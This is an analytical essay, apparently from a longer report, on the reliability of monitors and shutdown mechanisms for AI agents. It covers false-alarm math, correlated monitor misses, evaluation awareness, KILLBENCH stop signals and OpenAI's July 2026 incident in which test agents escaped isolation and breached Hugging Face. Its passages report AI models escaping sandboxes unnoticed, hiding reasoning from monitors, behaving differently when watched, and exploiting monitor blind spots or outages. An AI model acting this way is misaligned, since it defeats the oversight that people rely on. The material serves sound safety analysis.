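The Kerckhoffs compromise requires withholding a schedule but not lying about it. Invented test scenarios go beyond withholding information because they present false events as real. *Being honest with AIs* suggests telling a system that some of its information is false without saying which parts. Its author would not call this deception, and expects the remaining uncertainty to provide most of the benefit. The draft honesty policy adds markers for statements that the developer vouches for. The developer would use them rarely and continue its ordinary behavioural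 tests without them. This would work only if the markers were hard to forge and the developer never broke its word.

Secret checks are also harder for outsiders to audit. If a company announces that it inspects 10% of runs at random, a regulator can count the inspections in last month's records. But if the monitor's existence is secret, the regulator first has to be told about it, and so does everyone who needs to verify the regulator's work. The calculation for copies of an agent applies to people too. If 50 people know, and each has an independent 1% chance of revealing the secret, the chance of a leak is about 39%.

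## Calculations of how reliable the monitor itself can be

A monitor can be unreliable even when it is secret. Like a refinery's emergency shutdown system, it can fail to act when it should or trip when it shouldn't. False trips are easy to underestimate because real violations are rare.

### Why most alarms are false

A hypothetical company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs a day, and 10 of those runs break a limit. The company's detector catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate runs. It therefore raises 9 true alarms a day and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Expecting most alarms from such an accurate detector to be real is the base-rate fallacy, which overlooks how rare violations are.

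Catching more violations would barely help, since a detector that caught all ten would still raise 1,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in 1,000 to about one in 110,000.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argued that because intrusions on computer networks are rare, software that looks for them needs a very low false-alarm rate to be useful. Axelsson assumed a small site with a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He believed that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all of them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security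 Operations Centers* (2026) still calls the base-rate problem a primary driver of alert fatigue.

Test results can hide how many false alarms a monitor would raise in real use, because researchers fill their tests with violations. *StepShield* (2026) reports a monitor that caught 95.4% of rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. About 60% of its alarms were real in a test where 8.1% of runs were rogue. If the same monitor checked a million runs a day and 10 were rogue, it would raise about 56,000 false alarms a day, and only one alarm in 5,900 would be real. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids scores that depend on how common misuse is, and reports how much misuse a monitor catches within a fixed limit on false alarms. However, that limit allows flags on up to 10% of harmless runs, or about 100,000 false alarms a day at the same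 volume.

It also matters whether the false-alarm rate applies to runs or to single actions. If an agent takes 100 actions in a run and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of actions, about 9.5% of legitimate runs will contain at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. In practice false alarms tend to cluster, so slightly fewer runs are affected. A monitor in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% per call. If its errors had been independent, 69% of episodes would have contained at least one flag, but only 59% did.

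### What the false alarms cost

If every alarm in the first example triggers a shutdown, the company halts about 111 legitimate runs for each violation it stops. This is worthwhile only if an average violation does more than 111 times as much damage as a false alarm. If an interrupted run wastes $50 of work, the average violation has to cost more than about $5,600. A trading agent could easily lose that much, but a purchasing agent with a $500 budget could not.

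The harm from a false trip also depends on how much the layer stops. If each alarm halted every agent in the company, they would all stop every 86 seconds and get hardly any work done. By contrast, OpenAI describes a monitor for long-running tasks that can pause the session and alert the user, so a false trip may cause only a delay.

Human review avoids the needless shutdowns, but at ten minutes an alarm, 1,009 alarms a day take 168 hours to review. That requires 21 reviewers working eight-hour shifts without a break, every day of the year. Each reviewer would judge 48 alarms a shift and see a real violation every two or three days.

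Few people could stay alert under those conditions. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews and then gets steadily worse. On a deliberately difficult set of 125 agent actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the reviewer checked everything, compared with 42% when the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64% of actions. Turan assumed the rate of fatigue instead of measuring it in people, so the exact percentages mean little, but the simulation illustrates how extra review can make a system less safe.

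A company could instead have a second detector examine only the alarms from the first. If it confirmed 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 8 true and 10 false alarms would remain, which one person could handle in a morning. The calculation works only if the second detector does not make the same mistakes as the first.

### Failure on demand

An accurate detector is useless if the actuator it triggers doesn't work, for example because a password has expired. This kind of fault goes unnoticed until someone tests the safety system or needs it. Safety engineers therefore calculate an average probability of failure on demand (PFD), which *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, also describes as the average share of a test interval that a safety system spends out of action.

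Take a layer that develops a hidden fault at a rate λ of 0.02 a year, or once in 50 years on average, and that engineers test fully once a year. The chance of a fault during the interval *T* between tests is about λ*T*, or 2%. The fault can begin at any time, so on average it lasts for half the interval before a test reveals it. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore about

λ*T* ÷ 2 = 0.02 ÷ 2 = 1%

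Monthly tests would reduce it to 0.08%. But a test helps only with the faults it can reveal. Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, gives a formula in its guide *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* in which the other faults remain until the end of the equipment's life. If the yearly test reveals 90% of the faults and the layer stays in service for ten years, the figure rises from 1% to 1.9%.

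The obvious remedy is a second channel, with its own detector and actuator, that can stop the system alone. If the two channels fail independently, the average chance that both are out of action is

(λ*T*)² ÷ 3 = 0.0004 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.013%

The chance that both channels are broken at once is slightly more than 1% of 1%, because both are most likely to be broken shortly before the next test.

Real channels often have something in common, such as a cloud account, a power supply or a software update. One fault can then disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. They write β for the share of failures that affect both channels, and the formula becomes

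(1 − β)² × (λ*T*)² ÷ 3 + β × λ*T* ÷ 2

exida, a company that certifies safety equipment, explains that one part of such a formula represents the redundant channels and the other behaves like a single channel. With λ*T* at 0.02, the single-channel part soon dominates:

| Share of failures common to both channels | Chance that neither channel works |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.013% |
| 1% | 0.023% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
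| 50% | 0.50% |
| 100% | 1% |

If a tenth of failures are common to both channels, the pair is about eight times as likely to fail as two independent channels. A third channel with the same weakness would hardly help, because the common failures alone give a 0.10% probability of failure. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) uses operating records from the petroleum industry to derive the fraction of failures that are common, β, for different kinds of equipment.

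### A second AI model as the backup

Safety researchers often compare layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. As *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains, an accident normally happens only when the holes in every slice line up. Two similar AI models are likely to share many weaknesses.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap by giving several monitors the same 560 agent actions, all of which they should have blocked. Two AI models from one company each missed 10.5%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time. When one model missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time. Yang also tested a layer of 174 fixed text-matching rules. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either model, but combining them with one of the models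 reduced the misses to 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected if their errors were independent.

Using a second model from another company may not help much. Yang found no clear advantage in doing so, and in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) an auditor from a different model family shared no fewer errors with the model it checked. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had made them, so the overlap may grow as monitors improve.

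Monitors' misses overlap partly because some cases are hard for all of them. If 80% of violations are obvious and each monitor misses half of the rest, each misses 10% overall. Both miss 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%, even if neither influences the other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives a general formula for one AI model that writes software and another that checks it. The chance that a flaw escapes is the product of the two average error rates plus their covariance, which measures how far the two tend to err on the same cases. Standards that require a checker from a separate organisation do not lower the covariance if both organisations use the same model. Yang could not establish how much of the measured overlap came from difficulty alone; estimates ranged from 32% to 62%.

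Fixed rules work well alongside an AI model only where someone has written suitable ones. Yang's rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set of cases they did not cover. On another research team's collection, where every monitor missed most of the cases, the rules also lost much of their independence. Improving one monitor can also fail to improve the combined system. An extra package of rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that three AI models had all missed.

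### Voting between monitors

Designers who install several monitors have to decide how many must agree before the layer acts. The table uses the earlier example of a million runs with 10 violations. Each monitor misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate runs, and all errors are independent.

| Monitors that must raise the alarm | Violations caught | False trips a day |
|---|---|---|
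| The only one | 9.0 | 1,000 |
| Either of two | 9.9 | 2,000 |
| Both of two | 8.1 | 1 |
| Any two of three | 9.7 | 3 |

With two monitors, designers have to trade missed violations against false trips. A majority vote among three monitors seems to avoid this trade-off only if their errors are assumed to be independent. If half of each monitor's false alarms come from something that also triggers false alarms in the others, a two-monitor system that trips only when both agree produces about 500 false trips a day instead of one.

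When every monitor has to flag a violation for it to be caught, shared misses do less harm than independent ones. Two monitors that each miss 10% of violations let through 19% if their misses are independent, but only 10% if they always miss the same ones. exida describes the same effect in an industrial shutdown system with four final parts that all have to work.

Experiments with AI models give mixed support for voting. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write 48 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, against 115 expected if errors were independent. Even so, a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the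 time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. These findings are compatible because the first study compared voting with an average version and the second compared it with the best model. Voting is most useful to a company that can't tell in advance which of its monitors is best.

### When the monitor breaks

If the monitoring layer crashes for an hour each month, the agents either stop (fail-closed) or keep running unmonitored (fail-open). Over a year, a fail-closed layer would block about 500,000 runs during those 12 hours to prevent about five violations. That is 100,000 blocked runs for each violation, far worse than the 111 false trips per violation from ordinary alarms. Given those figures, many companies would choose to fail open.

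The figures assume, however, that violations are no more common during an outage than at other times. An agent that can tell when the monitor is down might save its violations for those hours. One compromise is to let the agents keep working during an outage but block irreversible actions.

A fail-closed design also protects only against faults that the layer can detect. A monitor that reports every run as safe can keep sending its keep-alive signal, just as a faulty program can keep clearing its watchdog timer. The formulas for failure on demand mainly cover hidden faults like this one.

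### Who watches the monitor?

A second monitor could check the first, but then something has to check the second. If the first is silently broken 1% of the time and the second detects 90% of these faults, undetected faults fall to 0.1% of the time, and a third, equally good monitor would reduce that to 0.01%. As with extra channels, the gains stop where the monitors have the same weaknesses, and each one adds false alarms. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) concludes that people who rely on AI auditors must either be able to trust them or design a process that stays safe if they can't.

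The chain can end at something simple enough for a person to check completely. An engineer could insert ten known violations into the monitor's records every day and count the alarms, which would number about nine if the detector works and zero if it is broken. If the monitor is hidden, the engineer should use copied records, because a staged violation in the agent's own task might reveal the monitor. The test doesn't measure whether the monitor catches kinds of violation that the engineer has not thought of.

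Ghanem would leave the last-resort power to halt a system with people, since a fault or an attacker may have compromised every automatic check. But Ghanem notes that a reviewer who reads the machine's result first is no longer an independent check on it.

### Response time

A layer that works perfectly can still act too late. For an agent that does damage at a steady rate,

damage = rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

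The agent that ran up a $50,000 cloud bill was spending over $800 a minute. If a person took 30 minutes to review the alarm, the most OpenAI allows its staff, the agent would spend another $24,000. An automatic cutoff that took two seconds would limit the further loss to about $27.

If all nine detected violations a day cost $800 a minute, a 30-minute review of each would allow $216,000 of damage. Automatic trips would prevent nearly all of it but cause 1,000 false trips. As a rough rule, they are therefore the better choice if a false trip costs less than about $216, even before counting the reviewers' wages. It would often be better still to pause the agent automatically and let a person decide within 30 minutes whether to resume. The loss from a violation would stay near $27, and a false trip would pause the agent for up to half an hour.

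If an agent becomes ten times faster, the delay must shrink to a tenth to keep the damage the same. After an incident with its own models, OpenAI called for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". The formula also underestimates the damage from a system that can copy itself. If the number of copies doubled every five minutes, one agent would become 64 during a 30-minute review.

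Pramod and colleagues measured how many messages pass between an agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harm. The number was typically ten for one type of misuse and only two for another. At five seconds a message, a monitor would have 50 seconds in the first case and ten in the second. No reviewer could reliably act that fast, so the layer has to hold actions that can do damage this quickly until somebody approves them.

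### Faults that are not random

The formulas for the probability of failure on demand were developed for equipment that wears out. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* notes that they are mainly meant for hardware, which is tested and repaired, and models software as having a constant chance of failure each time it is needed. An AI detector doesn't wear out, and if it misjudges a certain kind of transaction today, it will probably still do so after next month's test unless somebody changes it.

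This limits what redundancy can achieve. If a layer's detector misses 10% of violations and its actuator fails 1% of the time, the layer lets through 10.9% of them. Adding a second actuator that shares a tenth of its failures with the first reduces this only to 10.1%. The money for a second actuator would be better spent on improving the detector.

The formulas also assume that the need for a shutdown is unrelated to the state of the shutdown system. For example, a refinery fire is no more likely to start when the sprinklers are broken. With λ*T* at 0.02, about 20 out of 1,000 monitoring layers would develop a hidden fault during a year. Violations at random times would get through 1% of the time, but an agent that could recognise the broken layers and exceeded its limits only there would get through every time.

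An average miss rate is misleading in the same way. A detector that misses 10% of violations may catch nine kinds every time and never catch the tenth. If a capable system finds the tenth kind, by reasoning or trial and error, the detector will miss all of its violations, and so will every other monitor with the same gap. Yang tested the monitors on a fixed set of actions, with no opponent adapting to the monitors, and warns against treating the results as evidence of protection from an attack aimed at the cases that all the monitors miss.

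Calculated failure rates for a monitoring layer are best cases. They are most useful for rejecting designs, since a layer that fails too often from accidental faults will also be too unreliable against a system that looks for faults.

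## Laboratory tests of monitors and stop signals

To help estimate a monitor's reliability, researchers stage violations and count how many it reports. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how Anthropic and OpenAI test their monitoring of agents that work inside the companies. The companies construct records of an agent doing something harmful, called synthetic attacks, and check whether a second AI model flags them. In normal use, this model reads the agents' records after they have acted, and people examine what it flags.

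### From a flag to a caught violation

A violation is caught only if the monitor reads the run and flags it, later filters keep the case, and the reviewer recognises the problem. GovAI points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer.

The missing figures can matter more than the published one. Suppose a company reports only that its monitor flags 90% of the violations in the runs it reads. If the monitor reads a quarter of all runs, the filters keep 80% of those flags, and reviewers recognise 90% of the violations that reach them, the company catches 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 16% of all violations.

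Anthropic has disclosed how much its monitors read. A security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the shares for the company's internal use of its models:

| Internal activity | Share the monitors read |
|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning, from common agent software | All |
| Responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls by common coding agents | 25% |
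| Other requests with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

With 0.2% coverage, even a perfect detector would miss 499 out of 500 violations. Coverage is much higher for the agents that Anthropic's staff use most. About half of the text those agents process reaches a monitor that sees both the request and the response. A second stage removes false alarms and leaves about 50 runs a week for researchers to read. A small team can comfortably handle that number, but it is low partly because the company leaves a lot of activity unread.

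Anthropic has also had people attack the monitoring to test it. According to the same review, an employee of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks on this in February and March 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The scope of such tests is easy to overstate. Anthropic had to correct its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, to make clear that its testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system.

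### The same monitor against better attacks

A monitor's catch rate also depends heavily on the attacks it faces. Faisal (2026), in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, describes an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers gave an agent 30 jobs setting up cloud computing systems. Each job came with a secret harmful task, such as turning off two-factor authentication, and an instruction to avoid detection. A monitor built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read everything the agent did, including its written reasoning.

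The monitor missed between 0.2% and 0.5% of successful harmful actions when the researchers prepared the attacks with standard methods. When they prepared the attacks more carefully, the same monitor missed up to 23%.

The test used a retired monitor and an agent running on Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. Newer monitors may do better, though they will also have to watch more capable agents. The result is still a good reason to distrust any catch rate published without a description of how hard the testers tried to evade the monitor. It also limits how far the earlier reliability calculations apply, because a miss rate of 0.2% may be a fair estimate for careless violations but 100 times too low for deliberate ones.

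### Why repeating a check adds little

Running a monitor again helps only with the attacks it missed by chance.

Suppose a company runs each of 40 simulated attacks past its monitor ten times. The monitor never catches 20 of them, always catches eight, and catches the other 12 about half the time. On average it catches 35%. If each reading were an independent 35% chance, almost no attack would escape ten readings. The actual results would be much worse:

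| Readings of each attack | Caught if misses were independent | Caught in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 58% | 43% |
| 5 | 88% | 49% |
| 10 | 99% | 50% |

Nearly all the benefit of repeated readings comes from the 12 attacks that the monitor catches on some readings and misses on others. Ten readings are no better than one for the 20 attacks it never catches, as in a common-cause failure. A useful test report would therefore give the results for each attack.

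The pattern also affects a common argument for relying on imperfect monitors, that a system with bad aims would have to act on them, or at least reason about them, so many times that it would be caught at least once. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, interprets part of Anthropic's August 2026 case for low risk as this argument and is sceptical of it. In the example, a system that picked attacks at random would have only a 12% chance of escaping notice five times in a row, but one that kept to one of the 20 blind spots would escape every time. The argument is therefore quite strong for a clumsy or erratic system but weak for one that repeats whatever has worked.

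### Monitors that read reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor that reads it may learn what an agent intends before any harm occurs. In its *Technical primer* (2026), AISI defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In December 2026 the institute published results from its tests of models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

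One of these properties is a model's need to write down its reasoning. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed problems of about six minutes. A monitor can't read steps that a model never writes, so for a growing range of tasks the written reasoning may leave out the steps that matter.

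AISI also found that recent models are better than older ones at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, although this is still difficult to sustain over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not report how often models do this in ordinary use.

A further experiment tested a monitor that has access to an agent's actions but not its reasoning. The researchers told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards turned off, escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for the newest model in the study, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT.

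These percentages leave out the runs in which the model refused. Mythos 5.2 refused 64% of the time, so out of 100 runs it would have made 36 attempts and escaped unnoticed about 16 times. Some of the other attempts failed because the sandbox held, so 45% is not the monitor's miss rate. The monitor detected nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated series of actions. A stronger sandbox may therefore stop some attempts and make the rest easier to notice.

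According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic argued in August that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, partly because they performed poorly when they had to reason without writing or to disguise their actions. The December results don't refute that judgement, because they come partly from newer models, one of them from another company. But they suggest that this kind of argument needs fresh tests with each new model.

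### Monitors that read internal activity

If written reasoning becomes less informative, a monitor might instead examine the model's internal activity, the patterns of numbers inside the network as it works. The first stage of OpenAI's monitor already does this. Anthropic researchers have developed tools that translate some of this activity into ordinary text, and the company uses these tools to build monitors for its models in public use.

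The main attraction of such a monitor is that it doesn't depend on what the model writes, but it is hard to know whether the translation is right and complete. In the *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain, while translating internal activity into text is proving workable. The team nevertheless judges that its tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This judgement deserves considerable weight because the team builds the tools and would have most reason to promote them. For now, internal monitoring is better used as a second source of evidence than as a replacement for limits that software can enforce by counting.

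### When a model suspects a test

All these catch rates come from tests, and a model may notice that it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

Suppose a purchasing agent breaks its spending limit in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the testers will measure a violation rate of about 1.4%. If it suspects one in only 20% of ordinary runs, the real rate will be 8.2%, about six times as high.

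The testers could try to correct for this by examining only the runs in which the agent suspected nothing, but that would leave only 40 of 1,000 test runs. Even if none of the 40 contained a violation, the true violation rate when the agent suspects nothing could still be as high as 7%. Those runs might also be unusual in some other way, such as having especially simple tasks.

However, suspicion is a problem only if it changes what the agent does. If an agent breaks its limit equally often whether or not it suspects a test, the result is accurate even if it suspects a test every time. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls this evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks for it in the document that sets out how Claude should act. Anthropic permits Claude to point out that it may be in a test but wants it to behave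 consistently anyway.

Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 come closer to measuring the effect. A reviewer with tools for reading the audited model's internal activity examined each audit record, and a second model scored the record from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more means the reviewer linked this awareness to a specific choice by the audited model. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of records, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

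The 96% counts cases in which the model considered the possibility, while the 43% counts cases in which the suspicion influenced a choice. The figures come from different tests, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. Even the 43% does not measure whether the choice became safer or more dangerous, or by how much, and cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of either.

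Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, found evidence that a model's suspicion that its situation is simulated does not always improve its behaviour. During one of AISI's hacking tests, Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When the researchers recreated the situation in simulation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The researchers saw similar results in models from other companies.

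A model can therefore show less restraint when it believes nothing is real, and that belief can be wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, because a model that stays within its limits while suspecting a test has shown only that it can, and might not do so when it believes the money is real.

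People disagree about how much less credit test results deserve when a model may know it is being tested. Mowshowitz reports Anthropic's position that this awareness only partly undermines its assessments. He thinks it could undermine them a lot, and even more when a model is dangerously misaligned, which is the case that matters most. This seems right, since such a model has the strongest reason to behave differently under test. If misaligned models are rare, though, the tests may still be fairly accurate for most models.

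These findings are discouraging for hidden monitoring, but the evidence is indirect. A model that suspects it is being tested has not necessarily discovered a particular monitor, and designers can hide a monitor in ordinary work more easily than they can disguise an artificial task. According to 凤凰网, AISI did find that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether they are being monitored. Designers should therefore not assume that an agent will behave the same way without visible monitoring as it does with it.

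### Stop signals that an agent reads

The final tests concern the actuator. Lee and colleagues built a benchmark, KILLBENCH, to test whether text placed in an agent's surroundings can make it stop. For example, a website owner who sees an agent collecting personal data cannot access the machine it runs on but can change what it reads.

The researchers set up copies of seven websites and wrote 550 harmful requests in eight categories, including harassment, cybercrime, misinformation and the collection of personal data. An agent received a request and started work, and the second page it opened contained a stop signal. The main score is the share of agents that halted as soon as they read the signal, before doing any harm. It excludes agents that had already refused the request.

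The researchers compared four signals. The first was a direct command to stop, disguised as a message from the agent's own platform. The second was a legal notice that cited computer-misuse laws and barred automated visitors. The third was a message that an automated search had selected because it stopped many different agents. The fourth was a meaningless string of characters, mathematically optimised to provoke a refusal. It hardly worked on any model and halted 3.7% of agents on average. The table gives the results for the other three signals on ordinary text-reading agents. Its last column shows the selected message's results on agents that the researchers had set up to ignore stop signals.

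| Model | Command | Legal notice | Selected message | Selected message, agent set up to disregard it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 73% | 83% | 19% |
| Grok-4.3 | 89% | 28% | 74% | 32% |
| Qwen3.6 | 45% | 14% | 48% | 13% |
| Gemma4 | 20% | 3% | 22% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5, with its safety training removed | 36% | Under 1% | 39% | Not tested |

In the best single result, the selected message stopped 98% of agents running a version of Grok-4.3 that could also see images. But the same message stopped only about a fifth of the ordinary Gemma4 agents. A website owner usually doesn't know which model a visiting agent uses, and so can't know in advance whether the signal will work.

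The legal notice stopped most GPT-5.2 agents but almost none of the agents without safety training. Such a notice works only on a model that has learned to respect the law, whereas a power cut works even on one that has learned to ignore everything its operators want. Stop signals in text are therefore least reliable when a shutdown is most urgent, because they depend on the system's cooperation.

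Websites' stop messages also reach agents by the same route as an attack in which criminals plant instructions in web pages to take over agents. Developers try to make agents ignore such planted instructions, and an agent that became better at this might also become better at ignoring a website's stop message, unless it could tell the two apart. Lee and colleagues regard stop messages as a stopgap until websites have an authenticated channel for telling agents what they may do.

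### What the signals do to harmless agents

None of the signals distinguished well between harmful and legitimate work. GPT-5.2 completed 78.7% of 250 harmless tasks when there was no signal. It completed 22% with the selected message on the page, 1.6% with the legal notice and 0.8% with the command, which means the command caused a false trip in nearly every agent that read it.

If one in 1,000 agents visiting a website were malicious and ran on GPT-5.2, the selected message would have roughly a five-in-six chance of stopping it. The message would also prevent the other 999 agents from finishing about 570 tasks that they would otherwise have completed. The researchers suggest limiting this damage by placing signals only where harm is concentrated, such as on payment pages and in tools for exporting data in bulk. But a signal on a shop's payment page would also tend to stop customers' agents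 from buying things.

The halt rates are also upper limits, because the experiment ensured that every agent that kept working saw the signal. A real agent might never open the page, or its software might cut out that part of the text. Each result comes from a single run of the requests, and some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Qwen3.6 completed 60.5% of the harmful requests with no signal, but 90.9% when the page contained the meaningless string. That string should have made little difference, so small gaps between models or signals may not mean much. The gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemma4 is too large and consistent to dismiss for that reason.

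KILLBENCH tests agents that are carrying out a malicious user's request, not agents with their own reasons to avoid shutdown. In other laboratory tests, some models have interfered with their own shutdown, although Thorstad's examples suggest that unclear instructions partly explain this. An actuator that cuts off credentials or power works the same way whether an agent is confused or resisting, provided the agent cannot reach it.

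## What happened when AI companies had to detect and stop their own systems

The fullest public record of a company detecting and stopping its own agents comes from OpenAI's incident of July 2026. While OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they left each other notes on an internal service for software packages and used it to reach the internet.

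OpenAI has published a timeline, much of it to the minute. The last column counts the days since staff noticed the first sign.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Day |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | 0 |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 32 |
| 5 July | After a second alarm, OpenAI opens a security incident and takes the service offline | 40 |
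| 8 July | The agents are online again and start a new message board on the rebuilt service | 43 |
| 11 July | The agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers | 46 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | 51 |
| 19 July | A third alarm leads OpenAI to begin stopping the test runs | 54 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion | 55 |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the last version it has found of the research models | 64 |

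OpenAI's cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July after the repairs, so 54 days is the time from the first sign to the start of a lasting stop. Detection took little of that time, because the internal team noticed the activity at about the time the agents first got online. Stopping the test was also fairly quick once responders began. Nearly all of the delay was between noticing the problem and deciding to act on it.

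### A true alarm that stopped nothing

The alarm on 27 June was correct. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the service as a message board and a way to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run could continue, a decision that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists among several missed warnings. The alarm may have looked false to them because hacking was the purpose of the test.

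Information also didn't reach the right people inside the company. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. The company is now writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

OpenAI learned of its own role partly from the victim, Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. OpenAI then learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them during its own investigation, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a reconstruction based on OpenAI's talk at a security conference.

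The attack had ended a week earlier, possibly by accident. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face could overcome the attack only because many of the agents ceased to exist. METR and Redwood Research, which reviewed the incident at OpenAI's request, could not establish why, but they thought OpenAI had probably shut down those agents' evaluations without realising what the agents were doing.

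### Monitors that were not running

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning. They covered many of its training runs and a large majority of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations, so the quality of the detector made no difference. The company had also removed other protections to measure the model's full hacking ability, which left the runs most likely to produce a violation among the least protected. It later found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products.

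Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it had only reviewed a sample of records afterwards.

OpenAI reports that the monitor it now uses would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and continued the attack.

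The claim should still be treated with caution. OpenAI used what it learned from investigating the incident to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour, and if the current monitor includes those improvements, the incident is no longer a fair test of it. The company also does not say how many false alarms the monitor would have raised over the same weeks. Even when a monitor pages someone, that person still has to decide what to do. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, staff had an alarm and an accurate explanation of it, and they let the test continue.

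### What the rebuild left in place

After taking the service offline on 5 July, OpenAI preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route they had used to gain administrator access. A rebuilt version came online early on 6 July, although OpenAI's shorter account dates the rebuild to 8 July. The rebuild erased the agents' shared notes as a side effect. At 00:06 GMT on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

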